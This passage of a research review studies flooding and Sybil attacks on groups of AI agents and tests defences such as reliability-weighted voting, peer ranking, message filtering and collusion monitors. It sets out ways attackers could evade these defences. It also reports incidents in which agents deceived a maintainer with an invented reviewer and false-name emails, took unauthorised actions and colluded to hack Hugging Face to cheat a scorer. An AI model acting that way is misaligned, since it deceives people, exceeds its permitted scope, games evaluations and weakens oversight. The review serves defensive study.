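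A decision-maker could avoid this attack by ignoring the group. Stan and Napoletano tested a system in which one model writes arguments for and against each option and another scores them, without reading anything from the group's three agents. Its accuracy on claims was 78.8% whether or not the agents were hostile, but fell by 24 to 28 points when they made the argument-writing model hostile.

### Weighting votes by reliability

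Majority voting gives a persistent liar the same influence as an honest agent. Stan and Napoletano instead weight each agent by its record on questions with known answers. They ignore the agents' arguments and confidence, and track only which answers each agent proposes, challenges or accepts from another agent.

The weight follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that an agent is right with probability μ and votes "safe". If the package is safe, the agent casts this vote with probability μ. If the package is unsafe, it does so with probability 1 − μ. Its vote therefore multiplies the odds that the package is safe by μ/(1 − μ). When votes are independent, their effects on the odds multiply, so the logarithms add up. The weight of each vote is

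w = log[μ/(1 − μ)].

An agent with reliability μ = 0.6 has a weight of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. An agent that guesses at random has μ = 0.5 and a weight of 0. An agent with μ = 0.2 has a weight of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so its vote for "safe" counts as evidence that the package is unsafe. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that these weights give the best possible decision between two answers if the votes are independent and the reliabilities are known.

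Suppose two attackers with μ = 0.2 vote "safe" and one honest agent with μ = 0.6 votes "unsafe". A majority vote returns "safe". In the weighted vote, each attacker's "safe" vote adds 1.39 in favour of "unsafe" and the honest agent's vote adds 0.41. The total log-odds are 3.18, or odds of 24 to one, which gives a 96% probability that the package is unsafe.

These values are close to those measured in the experiment. The attackers' reliability was between 0.18 and 0.24, and the honest agents' reliability was about 0.65 with one attacker and 0.55 with two. The next table compares majority voting with several ways to use an agent's record.

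| Rule | Claims, one attacker | Claims, two | PubMedQA, two | MMLU, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3% | 36.9% | 20.9% | 43.3% |
| Vote without agents that score below chance | 75.1% | 66.1% | 57.0% | 68.3% |
| One reliability per agent | 79.4% | 73.4% | 47.1% | 69.8% |
| Each agent's full pattern of errors | 81.2% | 89.2% | 84.0% | 72.1% |
| Logistic regression on the same records | 81.4% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
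| Reliability inferred from agreement alone | 66.4% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 0.1% |

Every method that used known answers did much better than majority voting. The method in the fourth row estimates how often an agent gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. This helps on PubMedQA because "yes", "no" and "maybe" mean the same thing in every question. On MMLU, where an option such as "C" has no fixed meaning, logistic regression did slightly better.

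With two attackers, the fourth method was right on 89.2% of the claims, compared with 75.8% with no attackers. The attackers knew the correct answers and reliably argued against them, so their votes were a better guide to the correct answer than the honest agents' votes. Real attackers' votes may be less informative, since few attackers will know the right answer to every question or lie about all of them.

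The last row shows the danger of estimating agents' reliability without known answers. This method rates agents as more reliable if they often agree with the others. Two of the three agents were attackers who agreed with each other most of the time, so the method rated them as reliable and the honest agent as unreliable.

About 25 questions with known answers were enough for most methods to approach their best accuracy, but estimates of an individual agent's reliability can still be wrong with so few questions. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a 15% chance of getting fewer than half of 25 questions right. A simple version of the formula would then count this useful agent's votes as evidence against its answers. Stan and Napoletano reduce this risk by using the test questions to choose how strongly differences in measured reliability affect the weights.

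### Discussion and repetition under attack

Stan and Napoletano's results also show that discussion can undo some of the protection. In groups without attackers, reliability-weighted accuracy on claims was almost the same whether the method used only first answers (74.8%) or the whole discussion (75.1%). With two attackers, accuracy was 93.3% using first answers and 73.6% using the whole discussion. The attackers' challenges had persuaded honest agents to change their answers. Kaesberg and colleagues found only a small loss from longer discussion in groups without attackers, so the loss may be much larger when some agents are hostile.

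In an earlier version of the attack, the hostile agents kept restating their positions and made about 2.9 moves per question, compared with one from each honest agent. When the program counted every move, plurality's accuracy fell to 29% because repetition gave the attackers extra votes. The accuracy of reliability weighting rose to 99.6% because the repeated moves provided more evidence against them. Stan and Napoletano considered both results distorted and limited the attackers to one move per round. A system that counts each agent once avoids the problem, provided that the attacker cannot create more agents.

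### Attackers with a good record

An attacker can make reliability weighting less effective by lying only some of the time. In a simulation with two hostile agents out of three, the method that estimates a single reliability for each agent was right on 91.5% of claims when the attackers always lied. Its accuracy was lowest, at 68.4%, when they lied 40% of the time, because their measured reliability was then closer to that of honest agents. Majority voting did worse in both cases, at 16.3% and 59.6%.

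The attacker can also change which agents are hostile from one question to the next. When two of the three agents were chosen at random for each question and always lied, the same method was right only 30.4% of the time. Every agent had an equally poor record, so the weights no longer identified the liars.

As with Abedini and colleagues' trust scores, the most damaging strategy is to behave well during testing and lie afterwards. Two such attackers reduced accuracy on claims to 17%, compared with 37% for majority voting. Regular retesting limits the damage. Accuracy was 45% when the attackers lied on a fifth of the test questions and 63% when they lied on two fifths. The method that uses the full pattern of errors recovered more slowly at first, reaching only 26% when they lied on a fifth.

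Retesting would not catch an attacker who lies about a single case, because an agent's general record is little guide to whether it has an interest in a particular decision. The author of the malicious package could run an agent that honestly assesses every other package but calls his own "safe". If the agent's measured reliability reaches 0.95, the highest value the method allows, its weight will be 2.94, more than the combined weight of seven agents with μ = 0.6.

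An attacker who knows about negative weights can also exploit them. In the earlier example, the two distrusted attackers could switch to "unsafe", the correct answer. Their votes would then count as evidence for "safe" and outweigh the honest agent's vote, giving a 91% probability that the package is safe. Stan and Napoletano did not test this attack, but they did find that a change in the attackers' pattern of errors removed the whole advantage of the fourth method and of logistic regression.

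### New identities without a record

All these experiments used three permanent agents, so they do not show what happens when an attacker registers new ones. A new agent has no record, so the system's designer must choose a default reliability for it. To calculate the effect of this choice with the formula, suppose five established agents with μ = 0.8 all vote "unsafe", and new accounts all vote "safe".

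| Default reliability of a new account | Weight | New accounts needed to reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 87 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 6 |

In Stan and Napoletano's method, an agent with an average record receives a reliability between 0.52 and 0.60. Treating newcomers as average would therefore let a large enough group of them win. With a low default, an attacker needs more newcomers, but only a weight of zero prevents any number of them from deciding the vote.

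A weight of zero has a cost, since it also silences honest newcomers until they have answered enough test questions. It does not stop newcomers from taking part in the discussion and persuading established agents, either. And it works only until the new accounts earn a record of their own. An attacker could run a hundred copies of one competent model, let them all pass the test and then direct them to lie together. (Reputation systems that try to limit such accounts are a separate kind of defence.)

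Even if the copies didn't lie, they would have too much influence. The formula adds their weights as if they erred independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes. A hundred copies with μ = 0.7 would have a combined weight of 85, enough to overrule sixty independent agents with μ = 0.8. Reliability weighting measures only how often each agent is right, so a hundred copies of one model get the same total weight as a hundred independent agents with the same records.

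### Results by decision rule

The percentages below come from different tasks and models, so only results within the same study are comparable. Stan and Napoletano's percentages refer to true-or-false claims.

| Study | Rule | Attack | Result | Not tested in this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Plurality and ranked ballots | Random voters replace some of ten agents | Most rules hold until about four are random | Coordinated or additional voters |
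| Zhao and colleagues | Judge that reads ten ballots | All ballots are random | GPT-4 falls from 82.1% to 70.9% | Ballots that all support one wrong answer |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Voting and consensus | None | The better rule depends on the task | Any attack |
| Hu and colleagues | Majority of five readers | Selected true posts from false accounts | Accepts false claims in well over half of cases | Readers with separate sources |
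| Hu and colleagues | Judge with the feed and five reports | The same posts | Accepts them modestly less often | The same judge without the reports |
| *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* | Synthesis | One deceiver among six agents | Win rate falls from 49.2% to 37.9% | More than one deceiver |
| Stan and Napoletano | Majority vote | Two attackers among three agents | Accuracy falls from 73.4% to 36.9% | Attackers added to three honest agents |
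| Stan and Napoletano | Synthesis | The same attackers | Accuracy falls from 71.8% to 48.3% | A synthesiser no stronger than the agents |
| Stan and Napoletano | Votes weighted by one reliability per agent | The same attackers | Accuracy falls from 75.1% to 73.4% | New identities without a record |

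## Tests of defences against flooding

A defence can act when participants join a group, when agents read one another's messages, or when a program counts the votes. Most tests use a fixed number of attackers or a replacement design, so they measure how well a defence works against a hostile minority but not how many false participants would defeat it.

### Checking who takes part

Some systems do not check agents' identities. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that recognise an agent only by its position in the workflow. If a call fails and the coordinating program retries it, the program accepts whatever process answers at that position. In 45 recorded runs, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that the same endpoint replied. An attacker who answers in an honest agent's place replaces an honest vote with their own.

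Signed credentials would prevent this substitution, but an attacker could still obtain many credentials. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity. The owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that an identity check took place without revealing the owner's details. This should make false identities cost money and expose their owners to punishment. The paper supports the proposal with a security argument but does not estimate how many false agents would still get in.

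The check limits a flood only if the system gives votes to entities rather than to individual agents, because one company may legitimately run thousands of agents. It also fails against hijacked agents, because their credentials are genuine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts taking over other people's agents as one way to carry out a Sybil attack.

*Binding Agent ID* adds a proof that a piece of data came unaltered from a particular server. In the package example, all twenty copies of the false security audit would pass this check, since each site did publish one.

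### Fortytwo's peer ranking

In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) describe an open network of nodes, each running a model that answers questions and judges other nodes' answers. Newcomers must prove their competence instead of their identity.

For each question, every node writes an answer and then compares randomly chosen pairs of the others' answers, giving a short reason each time. It never judges its own. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams, turns the comparisons into a score π for each answer, such that

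P(answer i beats answer j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j).

An answer with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 in three quarters of comparisons. Comparisons by nodes with a better reputation count for more. A node's reputation rises when its answers win and when its comparisons agree with the final ranking.

Larin and colleagues tested 35 nodes running three open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Peer ranking got 85.9% right, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. Weighting the comparisons by past performance added only 1.7 points in a separate test. The 35 answers and their comparisons took about 40 times as much computation as one answer and added at least two to five seconds of delay.

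In another test, some nodes ranked answers randomly or adversarially, and performance stayed above 70% with up to 30% of such nodes. The paper describes this as tolerance beyond the classical limit of one third, although 30% is below one third. If the 70% refers to accuracy on GPQA, an attack of that size could remove nearly all of the method's advantage over a majority vote with no attackers.

When the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the questions, such as a sentence about a cat on a roof, Fortytwo lost 0.12 points and five single models lost about six on average. The abstract describes this as resistance to prompt injection, but the remarks did not argue for a wrong answer. The test also involved no false participants, so it does not show whether Fortytwo resists flooding.

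### Fortytwo's untested protections

The parts of Fortytwo aimed at Sybil attacks exist as a design. A new node must first answer enough test questions correctly in its chosen subjects, and the questions vary so that it cannot memorise them. Each false identity has to pass separately, so adding more of them takes more work. An attacker with one competent model can still pass repeatedly, because the test does not show whether two nodes belong to the same owner.

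A second protection looks for nodes that rank one another unusually highly. For each pair, the system records c, the share of rounds in which one node put the other's answer in the top half. If N nodes ranked at random, c would average

N/[2(N − 1)].

The design reduces the weight for a pair once c exceeds a threshold, typically 1.2 times this average. It multiplies the weight by

exp[−λ(c − threshold)],

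with λ typically between 10 and 20.

With ten nodes, the random average is 0.56 and the threshold is 0.67. If a node always puts its ally in the top half, c = 1, and with λ = 10 the weight falls by 96%. The weight also falls by 90% when an honest judge puts an excellent honest node in the top half 90% of the time, so the penalty is almost as large as for colluders. The formula treats random ranking as normal, although ranking is meant to favour good answers consistently.

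Attackers could avoid the penalty by supporting one another in just under two thirds of rounds. They could also rank honestly for 99 rounds and collude in the hundredth, which would change c by about 0.01 at most. Trust scores fixed after a warm-up and votes weighted by past reliability are also vulnerable to attackers who behave honestly at first.

A third protection gives less weight to rounds with an unusual number of participants. In its mildest typical setting, a round with twice the normal number counts half as much. However, the discount applies only to reputation, so a sudden flood would gain little reputation but could still decide that round's question.

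Larin and colleagues report that in simulations, a Sybil attack was never profitable if λ exceeded 10 and entry was expensive enough. They give no data from the simulations, and their formula counts only the rewards the network pays its nodes. Whoever wrote the malicious package would also gain from its installation, and so could afford to lose money on the network. The attacker would benefit further if his nodes controlled the final ranking, because honest nodes would then lose reputation for disagreeing with it.

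### Letting each agent judge its neighbours

After a false participant has joined, honest agents can still ignore its messages. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, which a liar can easily fake. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) replace this self-reported confidence with the judgement of the agent reading the message.

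In the Self-Anchored Consensus procedure, each agent answers the question and uses its own model to score that answer between 0 and 1. It then scores its neighbours' answers in the same way. It discards up to F of the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, where F is set in advance. It then uses the remaining answers to write a new one, or keeps its old one. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

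Suppose F is 3, an agent gives its own answer a score of 0.8, and its six neighbours' answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent discards the three lowest-scoring answers. If the three it keeps came from attackers, it would read only false answers.

The theory therefore assumes that no reliable agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, counting honest agents that make mistakes as unreliable. It also requires a network so well connected that, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Discarding F messages then cannot split the network into isolated parts or leave an agent with nothing to read.

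If all seven agents in a group read each other, F can be 3, which is 43% of the group. This exceeds the one-third limit of Byzantine agreement, but the guarantee is weaker. The answers an agent keeps will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable answer, but the agents may not agree, and a high-scoring answer may be false.

Lee and colleagues tested different mixtures of seven agents on 30 mathematics problems. Four agents always ran on GPT-4o mini, and the weak honest agents ran on GPT-3.5. The adversaries repeated answers from a weak model and claimed full confidence. The table shows how often most of the honest agents ended with the right answer when all seven read each other.

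| Adversaries | Weak honest agents | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 60.0% | 93.3% |

The new method did much better than CP-WBFT, though the false confidence targeted exactly the signal that CP-WBFT relies on. Each added adversary replaces a weak agent, so the number of unreliable agents stays at three and the rows do not show the effect of a growing flood. On the full MATH-500 set, with one adversary and two weak agents, the new method reached 73% to 75%, compared with 47% to 50% for CP-WBFT.

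In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, four honest agents faced three adversaries on problems from a mathematics competition. With the filter, the honest majority finished with 93.3% right, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT. But the honest agents had all answered every problem correctly before they communicated, so a vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by at least four to three. Discussion lowered accuracy even with the filter, and it took 91 model calls, where the vote would have taken seven.

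A flood can defeat the filter by exceeding F. Raising F helps only if the network has enough links and the false answers score lower than the agent's own, so an attacker could also defeat the filter by writing false answers that the honest agents' model scores highly. Lee and colleagues point out a related failure in which an overconfident agent that is wrong scores correct answers below its own and discards them. They tested only groups of seven or nine agents and one kind of hostile behaviour.

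### Asking the same agent repeatedly

Some groups exchange numbers, such as a proposed position for a vehicle, instead of written answers. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) filter these messages by having an agent ask its neighbour several times with small random changes to the input, discard extreme replies and average the rest. The agent then makes its own decision in the same way. The method uses the randomness of a model's answers, a known weakness, to test whether an answer is stable.

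Let σ be the size of the random changes, p_A the probability of the agent's most likely decision and p_B that of the next most likely. The decision stays the same as long as the total distortion in the neighbours' reports is less than

(σ/2)[Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.128. Suppose each hostile neighbour shifts its report by 0.05. The total distortion from m such neighbours is 0.05√m, which is 0.122 for six and 0.132 for seven. The seventh therefore breaks the guarantee, although each lie is as small as before. Repeated questions also cannot expose an attacker that gives the same false number every time.

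### Correcting messages sentence by sentence

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter with a change to the vote. In its method, STAR, a language model checks every sentence of every message after each round. It marks each sentence true or false, gives its confidence, and corrects the false ones. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for the sentences marked false. If the score exceeds 0.3, the other agents read the corrected message, and the program excludes the agent from the final majority vote.

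In the main experiment, five agents, two of them malicious, discussed each question for three rounds. Independent attackers argued separately for an assigned wrong answer. Coordinated attackers read each other's arguments, then endorsed an argument if it was strong or supplied a new one if it was weak. The table gives the share of correct group decisions, averaged over three sets of 400 questions on general knowledge, common sense and logic.

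| Model | Independent, no defence | Independent, STAR | Coordinated, no defence | Coordinated, STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 80.7% | 56.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.5% | 62.3% | 17.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.1% | 66.9% | 16.9% | 67.9% |

Both kinds of attacker promote an assigned wrong answer, so the comparison isolates the effect of coordination better than the *GroupGuard* experiments did. Coordination still lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average, with most of the drop coming from GPT-5 nano.

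Luo and colleagues then switched off one half of STAR at a time. Under coordinated attack, average accuracy across all models and questions was 30% with no defence, 42% when STAR only excluded suspects from the vote, 63% when it only corrected messages, and 70% when it did both. The attackers therefore did more damage by persuading honest agents than by voting, as expected, since three honest agents can outvote two attackers if they all keep the right answer.

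STAR roughly doubled the number of tokens per question, from about 17,700 to 36,000. One rival method, ARGUS, used nearly eight times as many tokens as the undefended group and was less accurate. Another, G-Safeguard, uses a neural network to find and isolate suspicious agents in the network of messages. It was less accurate than STAR on average but better on some logic questions. With GPT-5 nano and coordinated attackers, for example, it scored 52% to STAR's 41%. Checking sentences for factual errors may miss an argument whose statements are each true but whose conclusion does not follow.

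It is not clear how much of the improvement comes from blocking the attack. The checker sees the question and writes correct statements for the others to read, so it may also help them answer. With STAR, GPT-3.5 groups under attack got about 77% of the general-knowledge questions right, while ten GPT-3.5 agents without attackers got 66% right in Zhao and colleagues' voting experiment. The two studies used different samples and prompts, but the gap suggests that the checker added knowledge of its own. A fair comparison would add the same checker to a group without attackers. Luo and colleagues report no such test, so the checker's effect on accuracy when there is no attack is unknown.

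STAR detected more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but the paper does not report how often it wrongly suspected honest ones. The threshold is low enough that one wrongly rejected sentence can push an honest message over it. As a made-up example, suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of honest sentences, each with a confidence above 0.3. An honest message of six sentences would then exceed the threshold 26% of the time, and at least one of three such messages would do so 60% of the time. Long honest messages would exceed it more often than short ones.

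The experiments also allowed STAR to suspect at most three agents per round. It did about as well with three attackers among seven agents, but it could not suspect all of ten attackers in one round. Attackers could avoid the checker by posting only true statements selected to suggest a false conclusion, as Hu, Huang and colleagues' attackers did with news posts. They could also attack the checker, as in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, which includes an attack that biases its verifier towards accepting unsupported claims. Like the clinical verifier in the false-adviser experiment, STAR moves much of the group's trust to one component.

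### Counting evaluators' scores

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) present DecentLLMs, a system that chooses the group's answer by scoring answers instead of counting votes. Worker agents answer at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic, and the answer with the highest combined score wins. Submitting an answer a hundred times doesn't add to its score, so an attacker has to get the evaluators to score its answer highly or become an evaluator itself.

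The system combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of scores. With only one criterion, this is the ordinary median. An extreme score shifts the result no more than a moderate one in the same direction.

Jo and Park tested flooding by adding false evaluators to a system with eight honest ones, a design few studies use. The false evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six false evaluators but chose the bad one with seven, even though the honest evaluators were still in the majority. A likely reason is that the seven sets of false scores were identical, while the eight honest sets differed and partly cancelled each other out.

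The ordinary median of the total scores would still have favoured a correct answer after a seventh false evaluator was added. Based on the published scores, two correct answers would have received 66 points and the bad answer 39. With an eighth false evaluator, the median would have failed too.

However, the test used only one question, and the bad answer was easy to spot because the researchers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers. Another worker had given a wrong answer that the honest evaluators rated nearly as highly as the correct ones. If we apply the ordinary median to the published scores, one false evaluator would be enough to make that answer win, with 85 points against 84 for the best correct answers. The number of false evaluators a scoring rule can withstand therefore depends on how well honest evaluators distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

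DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time on 100 exam questions. Jo and Park compared this with 64% and 50% for two systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others approve it, but they got those figures by assuming that the leader would propose an answer of a particular rank, without running the systems. They did not compare DecentLLMs with a simple vote, or with an answer from one of the evaluators, which ran on much stronger models than the workers. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, however many agents were hostile.

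### Simpler measures

The tests of Fortytwo, Self-Anchored Consensus, STAR and DecentLLMs do not isolate the effects of three simpler measures: allowing one message per participant, merging near-duplicates, and taking private votes before any discussion. Other results suggest some of the strengths and weaknesses of these measures.

A limit of one message per round stops a participant from gaining influence by posting more often. It does not stop an attacker from using extra accounts, and Cui and Du's attacker needed only one message to imitate several agents. The limit would have to cover length too, and the program would have to label each message with its real sender and remove text that imitates other participants. But a strict length limit would make it harder for an honest agent to explain a complicated error.

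Merging near-duplicate reports could reduce the effect of copied evidence, but it may penalise honest agents. In the package example, four agents independently find the password code and describe it in similar words. If the program merged their reports into one, two false reports that the attacker had worded differently would outnumber it. Merging would be safer if the program relied on a known common source instead of similar text.

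Private first votes have the best indirect support. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, first answers were better than those given after six rounds of filtered discussion. Stan and Napoletano's reliability-weighted votes were also much more accurate when based on first answers instead of the whole discussion. Private voting prevents participants from persuading each other before the count, and comparing first votes with later ones could reveal sudden shifts. But false accounts can still vote, and private voting cannot protect agents that have all read the same planted audit. It also fails when agents have to pool their evidence, as in Yan and colleagues' stories.

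### When honest agents agree

Any defence that treats agreement as suspicious will sometimes penalise agents for correct answers. Two independent agents that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them. If their accuracy rises to 99%, they will agree on 98%, which is hard to distinguish from collusion. In the package example, excluding three of the four agents that found the malicious code would turn a four-to-one majority into a tie.

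*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests collusion monitors on groups that include honest ones that look guilty. Members of these honest groups coordinate honestly in a private channel, refuse instructions to collude, openly state a preference, or face costs that push them all towards the same choice. The monitor reads each agent's public messages and its activations, the numbers inside the model as it writes. The study sets alarm thresholds so that at most 1% of honest groups cause an alarm, or 0.1% where it has enough honest examples to measure this.

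Even such low false-alarm rates can be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 group decisions involve an attack and a monitor detects 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 honest groups, so only one alarm in twelve would be correct. At 0.1%, about half would be correct. A system that automatically excludes suspects needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that refers them to a person for review.

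An agent's activations might distinguish collusion from agreement better than its messages do, but an outsider will probably not let the group inspect the agent he brings. The signals may also depend on how the collusion arose. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) found that detectors trained on agents told to collude worked only partly when agents colluded without being told to.

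*Colosseum* (2026) measures how far a coalition's actions serve its own aim at the expense of the whole group's goal, rather than how much its members agree. Agents that agree because they are right would pass this test, since their agreement serves the shared goal. The measure works well in an artificial task with a known best outcome, but applying it to a dispute over whether a package is safe would require already knowing whether the package is safe.

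## Observations of systems in use

Real incidents are harder to classify than experiments, in which researchers choose the attacker, the group and the question. An incident is not a flooding attack on a group of agents if an agent uses false identities to pressure a person, or if many agents influence one another without any attacker.

### False identities against a human maintainer

In July 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented a reviewer to vouch for it. The agent was being tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the task was to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but that AISI had given the agent access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

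Willison (2026) reproduces the sequence of events from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub and chose a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It submitted a change containing malicious code. When another user publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the model's reasoning, it timed this comment to appear a few minutes after the denial so that readers would take it for independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for its verification. The agent also emailed both project maintainers under false names.

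A maintainer refused the code. The attack used one invented reviewer in the public discussion, so it relied more on apparent independence than on numbers. Further endorsements might not have helped, because the maintainer could refuse a change however many people supported it, and anyone could inspect the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. Even so, AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

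AISI ran its challenges 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so there were far fewer than 19 separate incidents. AISI had neither told the agent to deceive people nor forbidden it to, and is unsure when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

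More false identities might make a minority view look like general agreement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026) argues that coordinated agents can manufacture false consensus among people. The threat to democracy is a forecast, and the AISI incident supports only a small part of the argument, by showing that an agent can invent a supporter and disguise the coordination without being told to. The agent created no consensus, and its target was a person, not a group of agents.

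### Agents that drew one another into an attack

Also in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how this happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

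OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and intended each to work in isolation. But the agents installed software from a shared repository, where they could create directories and see each other's. One agent with an impossible task used a directory name to ask for help. Others, many of them also stuck on impossible tasks, came across the messages while looking for ways to cheat. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In all, about 1,200 agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

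The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of their attempts to cheat, hoping to find records there that would reveal how the scoring program worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials on the internet, and early the next day it found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the method and posted the result. The share of the message board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

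Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scoring program | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
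| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not check these labels in detail, but the labels suggest that most agents joined because they expected to find something useful. The agents also had evidence that the method worked, since another agent had reproduced it. Conformity may still have contributed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Messages about the attack multiplied as the evidence for it improved, so the records do not show how much each influenced the agents.

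Some agents pressured others, mainly to take part in risky experiments. One agent had promised to run a test that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to postpone it. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own chances were already gone and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent came to agree in its reasoning, so this targeted persuasion did not require a crowd.

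Nothing in the main account of the investigation suggests that an outsider flooded the agents. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents whose records they held produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The 70,000 messages and files therefore came overwhelmingly from the agents' own cooperation. However, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They expect that some of the model's errors remain.

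### How an attacker could have used the message board

The board had weaknesses that a flooding attacker could have used. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures alone would not have stopped Sybil identities, because one agent can create many keys. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

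Volume caused problems even without an attacker. By 9 July the list of top-level messages had reached 14 megabytes, so one agent created a separate mailbox. Another agent had the same idea the next day, and the practice spread. Sorting messages took effort, much as irrelevant items delayed useful ones in the simulations by Hahn and colleagues.

The agents settled some questions by announcing a plan and going ahead unless another agent objected. One agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when a single other agent vetoed it as social engineering. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and proceeded when none came. Extra supporters don't affect the outcome under such a rule. An attacker could instead block plans with one fake participant, or post so many messages that other agents miss a proposal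 until the deadline has passed.

The agents' most serious shared mistake came from a document they had read. The paper that describes ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the answers, and they could have passed by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a nonexistent check by deception. A planted document could mislead a large group in the same way, though this paper was not planted.

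AISI saw similar cooperation on a smaller scale. According to The Record, agents in separate test sessions found one another through GitHub, shared credentials and left instructions for later agents.

### Accounts and votes on Moltbook

Outsiders came closest to flooding a group of agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post, comment and vote, and the votes affect which posts appear first. By default, each agent reads and reacts to posts every 30 minutes.

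On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an attacker could create accounts almost without limit. *Hacking Moltbook*, a review by the security company Wiz, found 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Fortune (2026) reported that the site had no checks to tell real agents from scripts. According to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?*, a Wiz researcher had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself, which would be a third of the total. But most accounts had little chance to influence anyone through discussion. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of those registered, had posted or commented during its earlier observation period.

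*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that four accounts had written 32.4% of 405,707 comments, or about 131,000. It concludes that one person controlled all four, partly because of a 12-second gap in the timing of their comments. The accounts mostly commented on posts with few upvotes, within minutes of publication, and seem to have used varied templates. This is clear evidence of a flood of comments from false participants, but the number of comments does not show whether they changed any agent's answers or actions.

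*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports another case, in which 136 account names posted an identical block of text 2,411 times. The text was a command for creating cryptocurrency tokens, so the posters may have repeated it to obtain tokens rather than to persuade readers. Posts about cryptocurrency received lower scores than others, which suggests that voting offered some resistance. According to the study, this resistance was too weak to prevent coordinated activity on the scale observed.

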